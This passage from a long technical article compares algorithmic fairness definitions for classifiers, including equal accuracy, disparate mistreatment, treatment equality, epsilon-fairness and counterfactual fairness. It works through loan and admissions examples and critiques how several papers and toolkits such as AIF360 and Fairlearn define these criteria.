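| Group 4 | 70% | 50% |

Groups 1 and 2 have equal accuracy but different selection rates, while groups 1 and 4 have equal selection rates but different accuracy. Neither condition implies the other, so equal accuracy is neither equivalent to disparate impact nor a relaxation of it.

Kingsman's own results also show that the two criteria differ. His target was a gap of at most one percentage point between groups on every measure. Without any constraint, his mortgage model already met that target for overall error by race, with a gap of 0.4 points, but its selection rates differed by 15.4 points. The constraints also affected accuracy differently. On the Adult dataset, accuracy was 81.4% when he required nearly equal selection rates by both sex and race, 78.5% when he required nearly equal overall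 error rates instead, and 77.4% when he required both criteria. If the criteria were equivalent, all three figures should have been the same apart from noise.

The entry should read "DM (OMR)", Kingsman's abbreviation for disparate mistreatment measured by the overall misclassification rate. The mistake did not affect his experiments, which measure selection rates and overall error separately, but it does affect anyone who uses the table to look up results. No other entry in his column of equivalents mentions the overall form, even though he trained his models on it. The corrected entry shows that his disparate mistreatment objective is the same as other papers' equal accuracy.

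A weakness of equal accuracy as a fairness criterion is that it treats false positives and false negatives alike. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with cases where the two are equally bad, and suggest a medical diagnostic tool as an example. In lending, equal accuracy can hide large differences in the kinds of errors groups face. An invented group 7, for example, has 30 true positives, 20 false negatives, no false positives and 50 true negatives. Its accuracy is 80% and half its members would repay, both the same as in group 1. But all 20 of its errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with 10 of the 20 in group 1.

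A related name needs care. Mitchell and colleagues describe "AUC parity" as the analogue of equal accuracy for scores. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, where a tie counts as half. If the score is only 0 or 1, this works out as

AUC = ½(1 + t − f),

where t and f are the true and false positive rates. AUC parity then requires t − f to be equal across groups, and that is not equal accuracy. Groups 1 and 6 are both 80% accurate, but their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.72. In the other direction, two groups with the same t and f have the same AUC, but their overall error rates can still differ if their base rates do.

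### What "disparate mistreatment" covers

Researchers disagree about how many of the five forms "disparate mistreatment" covers. Mitchell and colleagues read Zafar and colleagues as using it for all five, and so does Kingsman. Others use it only for equalized odds. Verma and Rubin list the two terms as synonyms, the dictionary in *Classification* marks "avoiding disparate mistreatment" as equivalent to separation, and Bargh and colleagues again equated it with equalized odds in 2026.

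The choice can reverse a verdict, as two pairs of groups from the examples show.

| Form | Groups 1 and 2 | Groups 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 50% |
| False discovery rate | 20% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| False omission rate | 20% and 5.9% | 20% and 20% |

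On the narrow reading, only the first pair is free of disparate mistreatment. If the criterion is equal false discovery and false omission rates, only the second pair is. Both pairs have equal overall error rates across groups, but neither satisfies all five forms.

The original 2017 paper encourages the narrow reading. Its training method handles only three of the forms, and its experiments measure disparate mistreatment by the false positive and false negative rates alone. Its remark that Hardt and colleagues' notion is "equivalent" also points readers towards equalized odds or equal opportunity. The narrow reading is also more practical. The paper says that satisfying all five forms at once appears to be impossible when base rates differ, so a criterion that required all five would have little value because almost no useful model could meet it.

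Still, the broad reading fits the paper's definition better than the narrow one, which describes what the paper tested. The paper lists all five equations under the name "disparate mistreatment" and uses weapon discovery rates as its opening example. It also leaves the false discovery and false omission forms to future work, which implies that they are part of the notion.

The longer article that Zafar and colleagues published in 2019 also leaves unclear which form "disparate mistreatment" refers to. It first describes disparate mistreatment as a difference in accuracy or error rate, which suggests the overall form. It then says that other authors call the notion equality of opportunity, which concerns false negatives, or predictive equality, which concerns false positives. The formal definition again has five forms, and the method still can't handle two of them.

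A claim that a model "avoids disparate mistreatment" is therefore informative only if it specifies which form is meant. Kingsman's notation makes the form clear with labels such as DM (FDR) and DM (OMR).

Even when a form of disparate mistreatment is named, it should be checked against the measured rates, because the training method may have targeted a slightly different quantity. The 2017 method's constraint for false positive rates averaged over everyone in a group rather than only over people with a negative outcome. In the bank example, that is like comparing 10 false positives per 100 applicants with 16 per 100, although both groups have a false positive rate of 20%. Zafar and colleagues changed the denominator in the 2019 article and noted that the earlier version would not fully remove disparate mistreatment when base rates differ.

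## Definitions with no equivalent among the three

Kingsman's table lists five definitions with no equivalent. It matches a sixth, fairness through unawareness, with disparate treatment, which is not one of the three core criteria. Treatment equality, Thorndike's criterion and counterfactual fairness are not in the table, and they don't reduce to any of the three either.

These definitions resist reduction for different reasons, and a few of them do become a core criterion under particular settings.

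| Definition | Why it does not reduce | When it becomes a core criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Uses an extra variable | Extra variable constant: disparate impact. Extra variable is the true outcome: equalized odds |
| Treatment equality | Compares a ratio of two cells | Never |
| Thorndike's criterion | Compares two totals within each group | Never |
| ε-fairness | Describes the data, not a model | Only in a restricted version: disparate impact |
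| General fairness (two definitions) | Covers a family of criteria | Zero tolerance, two outcome classes, right-or-wrong loss: equalized odds |
| Unawareness | Concerns the model's inputs | Never (it is close to disparate treatment) |
| Individual fairness | Needs a distance between people | Never |
| Counterfactual fairness | Needs a causal model | Never |

### Comparing people who are alike in something else

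Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates among people who share the value of some further variable, W:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = 2) for every value w.

The definition's meaning depends on W, which in the earlier bail example was a set of risk factors such as prior convictions. If W is the same for everyone, conditioning on it has no effect, and the definition requires equal selection rates. If W is the true outcome, the definition is equalized odds, as shown earlier. If W is every feature except the group, the definition requires equal selection rates for people who differ only in their group. This is Zafar and colleagues' condition for the absence of disparate treatment, so it is a form of unawareness.

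For any other W, the definition neither implies equal selection rates nor follows from them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. Most of the men choose physics and most of the women choose history. The table shows two possible admissions policies, which differ only in how they treat the women.

| | Men, both policies | Women, policy 1 | Women, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
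| Physics | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| History | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) |
| Total | 52% | 28% | 52% |

Policy 1 satisfies conditional statistical parity with W as the department, but its overall selection rates differ, at 52% and 28%. Policy 2 equalizes the overall rates but fails conditional statistical parity in both departments. Neither criterion implies the other, so *Classification* is imprecise when its dictionary calls conditional statistical parity a relaxation of independence. The main text more accurately calls it a "relative" of independence and separation.

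A group's selection rate is the average of its department rates, weighted by the share of its members who apply to each department. Conditional parity therefore guarantees equal overall rates only if both groups apply to the departments in the same proportions, or if every department admits the same share of its applicants.

Verma and Rubin tested the definition on the German credit data, with credit amount, credit history, employment and age as the legitimate factors. They report that men had a 46% chance of a good predicted score and women 49%, and conclude that the classifier satisfies the definition. These figures can't be averages of the conditional rates over all applicants in each group, because those averages would equal the overall rates, which were 81% for men and 75% for women. They must come from one combination of factors or from some other weighting, but the definition requires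 equality for every combination. With only 1,000 records and four factors, many combinations would contain very few people.

Their choice of factors is debatable too. Their list of legitimate factors includes age, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age. *Classification* warns against conditioning on a factor that a decision-maker uses to discriminate. For example, an employer who knows that one group has less education could demand more than a job needs and still pass any test that compares only people with equal education. A report that a model satisfies conditional statistical parity therefore means little unless the reader knows what W was and who chose it.

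### The same four counts, combined differently

Treatment equality, from Berk and colleagues, requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. In the bank example, the ratio is 10/10 = 1 for group 1 and 4/16 = 0.25 for group 2. The bank makes four bad loans for every good customer it turns away in group 2, compared with one in group 1. The model fails treatment equality although it satisfies equalized odds.

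Writing the ratio in terms of p, t and f explains the failure:

FN/FP = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/f].

The second factor is 1 for both of the bank's groups, so the ratio equals the odds that an applicant would repay, which are 1 to 1 in group 1 and 1 to 4 in group 2.

Treatment equality is not equivalent to any core criterion or combination of them. The core criteria amount to six equations, and a definition equivalent to any of them, or to several together, would have to imply at least one. Group 1 and an invented group 8 satisfy treatment equality but violate all six equations, so treatment equality implies none of them.

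| | Group 1 | Group 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 20 |
| False negatives | 10 | 15 |
| False positives | 10 | 15 |
| True negatives | 40 | 50 |
| **False negatives / false positives** | **1** | **1** |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 57.1% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23.1% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 42.9% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 23.1% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 30% |

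The example also shows a weakness of treatment equality as a fairness standard. The model makes 50% more errors in group 8 than in group 1, but the ratio is the same for both. The ratio is also undefined when a group has no false positives, as in group 7 from the previous section.

Verma and Rubin report that the ratio of false negatives to false positives in the German credit data is 0.56 for men and 0.62 for women, and conclude that the classifier fails this definition. Their other figures give different ratios. A group's share of false negatives is its refused share times its false omission rate, and its share of false positives is its approved share times its false discovery rate. The ratio is therefore (0.19 × 0.51)/(0.81 × 0.27), or about 0.44, for men and (0.25 × 0.37)/(0.75 × 0.26), or about 0.47, for women. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, though averaging the ratio over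 several test sets might. The recalculated gap is 0.03, which they treat as minor elsewhere, so the classifier arguably passes.

Robert Thorndike proposed a related criterion for educational tests in 1971. As *Classification* states it, the frequency of positive predictions in each group must equal the frequency of positive outcomes. In terms of the four cells,

TP + FP = TP + FN, and therefore FP = FN.

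Under Thorndike's criterion, the ratio of false negatives to false positives is thus 1 in every group where the model makes mistakes. The criterion implies treatment equality for such groups, but not the reverse, since two groups could share a ratio of 0.5. Groups 1 and 8 also satisfy Thorndike's criterion (50 positive predictions for 50 positive outcomes, and 35 for 35), so the same pair shows that it has no equivalent among the three definitions. The bank's original model fails the criterion in group 2, where it makes 32 loans but only 20 people would repay.

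Unlike equal selection rates, the criterion always allows a perfect predictor, because such a predictor gives each group as many loans as it has repayers. But it only constrains how many people in each group get loans, so the bank could give out group 2's 20 loans by lottery and still pass. Thorndike suggested meeting the criterion with a different cutoff for each group, which may conflict with the law on disparate treatment.

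*Classification* describes Thorndike's criterion as a weak variant of calibration that is in general "incomparable to sufficiency". Groups 1 and 4 satisfy Thorndike's criterion but not sufficiency, because their false discovery rates are 20% and 30%. Groups 1 and 6 satisfy sufficiency but not Thorndike's criterion, because group 6 has 20 positive predictions and 32 positive outcomes. The chapter's dictionary is harder to reconcile with this. According to the chapter's notes, Thorndike's criterion is one of Darlington's four. The dictionary lists Darlington's third criterion under separation and his fourth under independence, so Thorndike's must be the first or second. The dictionary labels both of those as relaxations of sufficiency. If a relaxation of sufficiency must follow from sufficiency, one of those labels is wrong.

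### ε-fairness: guessing the group

Feldman and colleagues introduced ε-fairness for an auditor who can see an algorithm's input data but not the algorithm itself. In their hiring example, if the auditor can't predict applicants' groups from their other features, no algorithm that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently.

The balanced error measures Bob's success. It is the average of two error rates: the share of group 1 that he places in group 2, and the share of group 2 that he places in group 1. A data set is ε-fair if every method of guessing the group from the other features has a balanced error above ε. No data set is ε-fair for ε = ½, because always guessing the same group gives a balanced error of exactly ½.

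This is a property of data, and it would be the same whichever model the bank used. Kingsman is right to leave it blank. But a restricted version does reduce. Suppose Bob sees only the model's yes-or-no prediction, and group 1 has the higher selection rate. His best rule is to guess group 1 for everyone approved and group 2 for everyone refused. He is then wrong about the refused members of group 1, a share of 1 − s₁, and the approved members of group 2, a share of s₂:

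balanced error = ½[(1 − s₁) + s₂] = ½[1 − (s₁ − s₂)].

For the bank this is ½(1 − 0.18) = 0.41. The opposite rule gives 0.59, and ignoring the prediction gives 0.5. Bob can therefore do no better than ½ exactly when selection rates are equal, which is the absence of disparate impact. For a smaller ε, the restricted version relaxes this criterion by requiring only that the gap in selection rates be less than 1 − 2ε. For instance, an ε of 0.45 allows any gap under 10 percentage points.

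The full definition lets Bob use every feature. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved that his lowest possible balanced error is then

½(1 − d),

where d is the total variation distance between the groups' features, meaning the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fit any one description. "Approved by the model" is one such description if the model uses only these features, so the gap in selection rates can never exceed d. ε-fair data therefore limits the gap for every model that anyone builds on it. The implication does not run the other way. A bank that approved applicants by coin toss would have equal selection rates even if the features gave away everyone's group.

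A high balanced error is less reassuring if the standard is a ratio, as in the 80% rule. Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a balanced error of 0.495, close to pure guessing, although one group is selected twice as often. Feldman and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to the minority's selection rate, β, so that a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a threshold of ε = ½ − β/8. They point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants whom it doesn't intend to hire. This lowers β and pushes the threshold towards ½, where a discriminatory process is hard to tell from chance.

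*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) fixes the mismatch by weighting Bob's two errors unequally. For a ratio of 0.8, the weights are 5/9 for the group with the lower selection rate and 4/9 for the other, and the ratio exceeds 0.8 exactly when the weighted error exceeds 4/9. The bank's weighted error is 5/9 × 0.32 + 4/9 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is below 4/9, so the bank fails, consistent with its ratio of 0.64, which is below 0.8. In the paper's experiment on the German credit data, which compared people over 25 with younger people, the weighted error and the ratio agreed for every model.

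*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists Feldman and colleagues' repair method under "Balanced Error Rate Parity". The error here is in guessing the group, since the sheet explains that the method keeps the balanced error above a threshold. The name is easy to misread as equal balanced error in predicting Y, which is ½(1 − t + f) in each group and would wrongly reduce the definition to AUC parity. The sheet also incorrectly describes the method as changing the labels. Feldman and colleagues change the features and leave the labels alone, but they write the features as Y, which may have caused the mistake.

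### General fairness: a family of criteria

Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, wanted definitions that would also work for numerical outcomes and numerical characteristics, such as students' marks and ages at the University of Genoa. They cut the outcome into K intervals and the protected characteristic into Q intervals. For each outcome interval k and group q, P(k, q) is the share of people in that group and interval whose prediction falls in the same interval. A model is ε-general fair if

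(1/KQ²) Σ |P(k, q) − P(k, q′)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all outcome intervals and all ordered pairs of groups.

In the binary case there are two outcome intervals and two groups. P(k, q) is then the true positive rate for the positive interval and the true negative rate for the negative one. Each gap appears twice in the sum, so the condition becomes

¼(|t₁ − t₂| + |f₁ − f₂|) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, both gaps must be zero, which is equalized odds. The absolute values prevent gaps of opposite sign from cancelling, as they can in the average odds difference. Groups 1 and 4 have an average odds difference of zero but score ¼(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.05 here. Because of the factor of ¼, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points in true positive rates if false positive rates are equal.

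The second definition, ε-loss general fair, replaces the shares with average losses and allows a different loss function for each interval. Oneto and colleagues note that it reduces to equalized odds when ε is zero and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. They also list a setting with a single outcome interval that yields equal average predictions. Other choices give other core criteria, all with ε = 0 and binary predictions:

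| Outcome intervals | Loss | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | Equalized odds |
| Two | As above for positive outcomes, always 0 for negative ones | Equal opportunity |
| One | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | Equal overall error rates |
| One | The prediction itself (0 or 1) | Equal selection rates |

The false discovery and false omission forms are missing because the definition sorts people by their true outcome and never by their prediction.

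Kingsman was therefore too cautious in leaving two entries blank. His table covers only the binary case, and it gives an equivalent for Donini's ε-fair, which also depends on a tolerance and a loss. By the same standard, both general definitions should have the same entry as equalized odds, "EO + DM (FPR)", with a note on the settings.

### How the model reaches its decision

The remaining definitions depend on how the model reaches its decision, which the four cells do not show. To illustrate this with the bank's tables, suppose two features, savings and a steady job, are equally good signs of repayment. In group 1, 40 of the 50 repayers and 10 of the 50 defaulters have savings, and the same numbers have a steady job. In group 2, 16 of the 20 repayers and 16 of the 80 defaulters have savings, and again the same numbers have a steady job. Some people in each group have savings but no steady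 job.

One model approves everyone who has savings. Another approves members of group 1 who have a steady job and members of group 2 who have savings. Both produce the bank's four-cell tables, with 40, 10, 10 and 40 in group 1 and 16, 4, 16 and 64 in group 2, so they either both meet or both fail each core criterion. But the second model approves applicants with savings and no steady job if they are in group 2 and refuses them if they are in group 1.

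**Unawareness** requires a model not to use the protected characteristic, so it separates the two models. Kingsman matches it with disparate treatment, which is nearly right. If a model doesn't use the group, its predictions can't vary by group among people with the same features, so P(Ŷ | X, A) = P(Ŷ | X). The converse can fail when a combination of features occurs in only one group, because the equation then holds automatically for those people, even if the model has a special rule for their group. In data with many features, almost every applicant is unique, so an auditor would do better to change the group in a record, rerun the model and check whether the prediction changes.

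When Verma and Rubin switched only the applicant's gender in the German credit data, the classifier's prediction changed for 8.8% of applicants. After they retrained the classifier without the gender features, no predictions changed. They conclude that no other feature was acting as a proxy for gender, but the test can't show that, because a model with no gender input must make the same prediction when only the gender changes, however many proxies it uses.

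The standard objection to unawareness is that other features can act as proxies for the protected characteristic. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals little, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly accurately. A model trained without the protected characteristic can therefore use these features to make essentially the same predictions as a model trained with it. Removing the characteristic can also do harm, for example when the right medication depends on race because of underlying causes that correlate with race.

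**Individual fairness** requires similar people to receive similar predictions. In the version that Verma and Rubin call fairness through awareness, someone defines a distance between any two applicants, and the difference between their predictions must not exceed that distance. If applicants with the same savings and job status count as identical, the first bank model passes and the second fails.

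For the same classifier, the result depends heavily on the distance used. Verma and Rubin first set the distance to 0 between applicants who differed only in gender and to 1 between all others, and 8.8% of applicants violated the definition, as in the switching test. They then defined distance as the age difference divided by the largest age difference in the data, 56 years, and compared predicted scores. Nobody violated the definition at an age difference of 5 years, but 6.7% did at 25 years.

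Individual fairness is especially awkward to apply to yes-or-no predictions. Two different predictions are 1 apart, so the definition allows them only for applicants whose distance from each other is at least 1. On the age scale, a one-year difference is a distance of about 0.02, so any model that approved one applicant and refused another who was a year older would fail. With a finely graded distance, individual fairness only makes sense for scores or for decisions with some randomness.

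**Counterfactual fairness**, from the paper of that name by Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. Kingsman took four other definitions from the paper but left this one out. It is a stronger requirement than the switching test, which changes "female" to "male" in a record but leaves the employment history as it was. A woman who had been a man might have had a different history. Working out what else would have changed requires a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which.

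Verma and Rubin express the idea by requiring that, in such a model, the prediction not depend on anything the protected characteristic influences. In their causal graph for the German credit data, gender influences length of employment and credit amount, which both influence the prediction, so the condition fails. But they drew the graph for illustration, and one in which gender influenced none of the prediction's inputs would satisfy the condition.

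Researchers also disagree about which influences should count. Oneto and Chiappa discuss college admissions in which gender can affect the decision directly, through qualifications, or through the choice of department. They show how to calculate whether a particular rejected woman would have been admitted if she had been treated as a man along the direct path, with her qualifications and department unchanged. Under policy 1 in the physics and history example, her chances would have stayed the same, because each department admits men and women at the same rate. Under full counterfactual fairness, her chances could have changed, because as a man she might have applied to physics. Conditioning on the department treats its influence as acceptable, which is an ethical judgement about why women choose history.

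### The limit of observed data

*Classification* calls a criterion "observational" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the features, the group, the true outcome and the score or prediction. All three core criteria are observational, and so are conditional statistical parity, treatment equality and Thorndike's criterion. An auditor can check an observational criterion from a sample of records, without looking inside the model or making assumptions about causes, and the only uncertainty is sampling error.

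Records alone cannot establish whether a model is counterfactually fair, because different causes can produce the same records. Suppose banks in two towns lend to everyone with a steady job, and in both towns fewer applicants in group 2 have one. In the first town, employers refuse to hire people from group 2. An applicant from that group who was denied a loan might have had a job, and so a loan, as a member of group 1, so the model is not counterfactually fair. In the second town, employers treat everyone alike, but the bank advertises to group 1 mainly at workplaces and to group 2 everywhere. Changing an applicant's group would not have changed whether they had a job, so the same model is counterfactually fair. The two banks' records could still match in every column, including features, outcomes and predictions.

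Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about who ends up in the data. Police decide whom to arrest and lenders decide whom to approach, so a model can meet a criterion among defendants or applicants even if the selection was unfair. To tell the two towns apart, an auditor would have to find out how local employers hire and where the bank advertised, because more records from the same pool would not help.

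## When equivalent definitions stop agreeing: tolerances, scores and more than two classes

The reduction applies when outcomes and predictions are binary and each definition requires exact equality between groups. In practice, groups almost never have exactly equal rates, most models produce a score before a decision, and many decisions have more than two possible results. Any of these can make otherwise equivalent definitions disagree.

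### Differences, ratios and relabelling

An auditor has to decide how large a gap to accept and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the true positive rates of two groups are 98% and 96%, so their false negative rates are 2% and 4%. The difference is two percentage points for both rates, but the ratio is 0.98 for the true positive rates and 0.5 for the false negative rates. If the auditor requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the model satisfies equal opportunity and fails the false negative form of disparate mistreatment, although the two criteria are equivalent when the rates must be exactly equal.

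For the same reason, the 80% rule can give a different result when an auditor counts rejections instead of acceptances. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, illustrate the rule with a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, so the practice fails. If the rate for Black applicants rose to 75%, the ratio would be 0.83 and the practice would pass. But the rejection rates would then be 25% and 10%, a ratio of 0.4, so the practice would fail if the auditor compared rejections.

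For selection rates s₁ > s₂, the two ratios are

acceptance ratio = s₂/s₁ = 1 − (s₁ − s₂)/s₁
rejection ratio = (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₂) = 1 − (s₁ − s₂)/(1 − s₂).

Both tests divide the same gap, s₁ − s₂, so the one with the smaller denominator is stricter. Counting acceptances is stricter when s₁ + s₂ is below 1, and counting rejections is stricter when it is above 1.

In employment law, the outcome to count is selection, because the rule compares "selection rate[s]" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Models that predict illness have no such convention. *Fairmetrics* includes an example model that predicted death within 28 days for 17% of female hospital patients and 8% of male ones, a ratio of 0.47, which fails an 80% test. The same model predicted survival for 83% of female patients and 92% of male ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

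Some papers apply the four-fifths figure to other rates. *fairmodels* (2021) describes an R package that by default accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 for all its metrics. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) restates the rule to require that a model's performance on each group be at least four-fifths of its best, but suggests a limit of 1.25 when the test uses a ratio of error rates. These tolerances can conflict. If a model is 95% accurate on one group and 90% accurate on another, the ratio of accuracies is about 0.95, which meets the four-fifths requirement, but the error rates are 5% and 10%, and their ratio of 2 exceeds 1.25.

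Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list demographic parity and disparate impact as separate measures. Both reduce to equal selection rates, but as they define them, demographic parity limits the difference between the rates and disparate impact limits the ratio. The two can rank models in opposite orders. A model with selection rates of 10% and 5% has a smaller difference than one with rates of 90% and 75% (5 percentage points against 15), but a worse ratio (0.5 against 0.83). *MIFair* notes that practitioners often accept differences of up to 0.2. A bank that approved 20% of one group and nobody from the other would be within that limit, even though its ratio would be zero.

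The covariance between group and prediction depends on the groups' relative sizes as well as the gap between them. The bank's 18-point gap gave a covariance of −0.045 with equal groups, but it would give only −0.016 if group 2 made up a tenth of the applicants. A fixed limit on covariance therefore allows a larger gap when one group is small.

Reporting several measures helps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports differences in selection rates and equalized odds, along with the disparate impact ratio where available. Reporting each group's rates is better still, because readers can calculate any of the measures from them.

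### One number for two gaps

Fairness software usually combines the two gaps in equalized odds into one number, but the packages do this differently.

AIF360, IBM's Fairness 360 toolkit, has an "average odds difference" that uses the formula from *Towards algorithm auditing*, averaging the two gaps with their signs so that opposite gaps cancel. The documentation wrongly states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", and IBM's *Average odds difference metric* makes the same mistake. In April 2024, a user objected in the title of an AIF360 issue to presenting the metric as a relaxation of equalized odds. Strictly, it is a relaxation, but it is not equivalent to equalized odds. AIF360 also has an "average odds error", which it computes from absolute gaps, so they cannot cancel.

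Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* also uses the signed average and treats values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable. Fairlearn, a Python library, returns the larger of the two absolute gaps by default and can return their mean instead. An older Fairlearn page describes only the larger gap. The mean option came out of a discussion in Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, where one participant was "very surprised" that AIF360 let the gaps cancel. The R package yardstick also uses the larger gap by default, as described in its *Equalized odds* page.

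Fairo's *Equal Odds Difference* adds the signed gap in true positive rates to the signed gap in true negative rates. The gap in true negative rates has the opposite sign from the gap in false positive rates, so the terms in this sum cancel exactly when those in the AIF360 average do not.

The table applies these summaries to three pairs of groups and shows the results as absolute values. Groups 1 and 4 have true positive rates of 80% and 70% and false positive rates of 20% and 30%. An invented group 9 has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. In Verma and Rubin's German credit data, men and women have equal true positive rates, but their false positive rates are 70% and 55%.

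| Summary | Groups 1 and 4 | Groups 1 and 9 | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average of the gaps | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Average of the absolute gaps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Larger absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Signed sum, using true negative rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |

Equalized odds fails for all three pairs, but each signed summary is zero for one of them. The larger gap and the average absolute gap avoid this problem. A limit of 0.1 on the larger gap keeps both gaps within 10 points, while the same limit on the average allows one gap of 20 points if the other is zero. The German credit classifier meets the limit on the average but not the limit on the larger gap.

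Fairlearn also has a ratio version, which by default returns the smaller of the true positive rate ratio and the false positive rate ratio. Its result again depends on which class is labelled positive. If true positive rates are 98% and 96% and false positive rates are 10% in both groups, the result is 0.98. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns the false negative rates, 2% and 4%, into false positive rates, and the result drops to 0.5.

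### Scores and cutoffs

When a model produces a score, equality can apply to the groups' average scores, their score distributions, or the decisions made after applying a cutoff. As the example with three loan tiers showed, groups with equal average scores can still have very different selection rates.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. The score is calibrated in both senses described earlier, so in each group 90% of applicants who score 0.9 repay, and likewise for the other scores.

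| Score | Group 10 | Group 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 applicants, 36 repay | 20 applicants, 18 repay |
| 0.6 | 20 applicants, 12 repay | 40 applicants, 24 repay |
| 0.2 | 40 applicants, 8 repay | 40 applicants, 8 repay |

The average scores are 0.56 and 0.50. What happens to the binary criteria depends on the cutoff.

| | Cutoff 0.5: group 10 | Cutoff 0.5: group 11 | Cutoff 0.8: group 10 | Cutoff 0.8: group 11 |
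|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 86% | 84% | 64% | 36% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 20% | 33% | 40% |

For the same model and applicants, the criteria the bank satisfies depend on the cutoff. At 0.5, selection rates are equal across groups, but predictive parity fails. At 0.8, predictive parity holds, but group 10's selection rate is twice group 11's and the false omission rates no longer match.

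Predictive parity fails at a threshold of 0.5 because of infra-marginality, described earlier. Approved applicants' average score is 0.8 in group 10 and 0.7 in group 11. At a threshold of 0.8, every approved applicant has the same score, so the averages match.

The cutoff usually depends on how much each type of error costs the decision-maker. As *Classification* explains, a cutoff of one half minimizes errors when false positives and false negatives are equally costly, and the cutoff should be higher when false positives cost more. If a bad loan costs four times as much as refusing a good customer, the best cutoff is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Two banks with different costs could therefore apply different cutoffs to the same calibrated score, and one could satisfy predictive parity while the other violates it.

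*Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching page, states that in binary classification equal calibration implies equal positive and negative predictive values. This is true if the score is itself the yes-or-no prediction, but not if the prediction comes from applying a cutoff to a score, as groups 10 and 11 show.

The *Fairmetrics* example shows how much a cutoff can magnify a gap. A random forest estimated each patient's probability of dying within 28 days, and estimates above 0.41 counted as predictions of death. Among patients who died, the average estimate was 0.46 for women and 0.37 for men, a gap of 9 points. But the model flagged 62% of those women and only 38% of those men, a gap of 24 points. An auditor with a 10-point tolerance would therefore find that the model satisfies balance for the positive class but fails equal opportunity. Among survivors, the average estimate was 0.15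 for women and 0.10 for men, and the false positive rates were 8% and 3%, so both gaps were 5 points.

### More than two groups

With several groups, exact equality still means that every group has the same rate, but a tolerance requires choosing which groups to compare. Feldman and colleagues compare each group with a default group, usually the majority, whereas the federal rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. If the default group has a selection rate of 50% and two others have 42% and 60%, the ratios to the default are 0.84 and 1.2, and both pass the 0.8 threshold. Under the federal rule, the group at 42% is compared with the group at 60%, and the ratio of 0.7 fails.

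Fairlearn lets users measure gaps between groups or from the overall rate. For the bank's selection rates of 50% and 32%, the gap is 18 points between the groups but 9 points from the overall rate of 41%. *Fairmetrics* covers only two groups, partly because there is no clear consensus on how to evaluate fairness across more.

*MIFair* avoids choosing pairs by measuring the mutual information between predictions and groups. When selection rates are unequal, this measure can disagree with others. In one experiment with 20 subgroups of the Adult dataset, *MIFair* compared its own training method with an earlier one that reduces the sum of the subgroups' distances from the overall selection rate. At the strongest setting reported, the earlier method had the smaller sum (0.081 against 0.191), but *MIFair*'s method had the lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054). This is probably because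 the sum counts every subgroup equally, while mutual information gives large subgroups more weight.

In the same comparison, the earlier method has a sum of 0.021 and mutual information of 0.32. Selection rates that close together contain almost no information about the group, so either there is a mistake in these figures or they must have been computed from different predictions.

### More than two classes

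Of the 20 fairness measures that Bian and You summarize, 17 are defined only for binary labels. A common workaround is to compare each class in turn with all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues tested whether this gives the same results as what they call native measures, which handle all the classes together.

They used two datasets with three classes each. For the Adult dataset, they constructed the classes from income and education: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The other dataset records whether students dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. They trained random forests with ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the data in turn, and averaged the results over the ten tests. Each comparison had three versions:

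- **Native:** a three-class model, scored by the largest gap for any class and any pair of groups.
- **Binarized afterwards:** the same model's predictions, with two classes merged before scoring.
- **Binarized before training:** a separate binary model for each class against the rest.

The gaps in selection rates between women and men in the Adult data were as follows. The native gap was 0.323.

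| Class compared with the rest | Binarized afterwards | Binarized before training |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, less education | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Low income, more education | 0.323 | 0.345 |
| High income | 0.274 | 0.261 |

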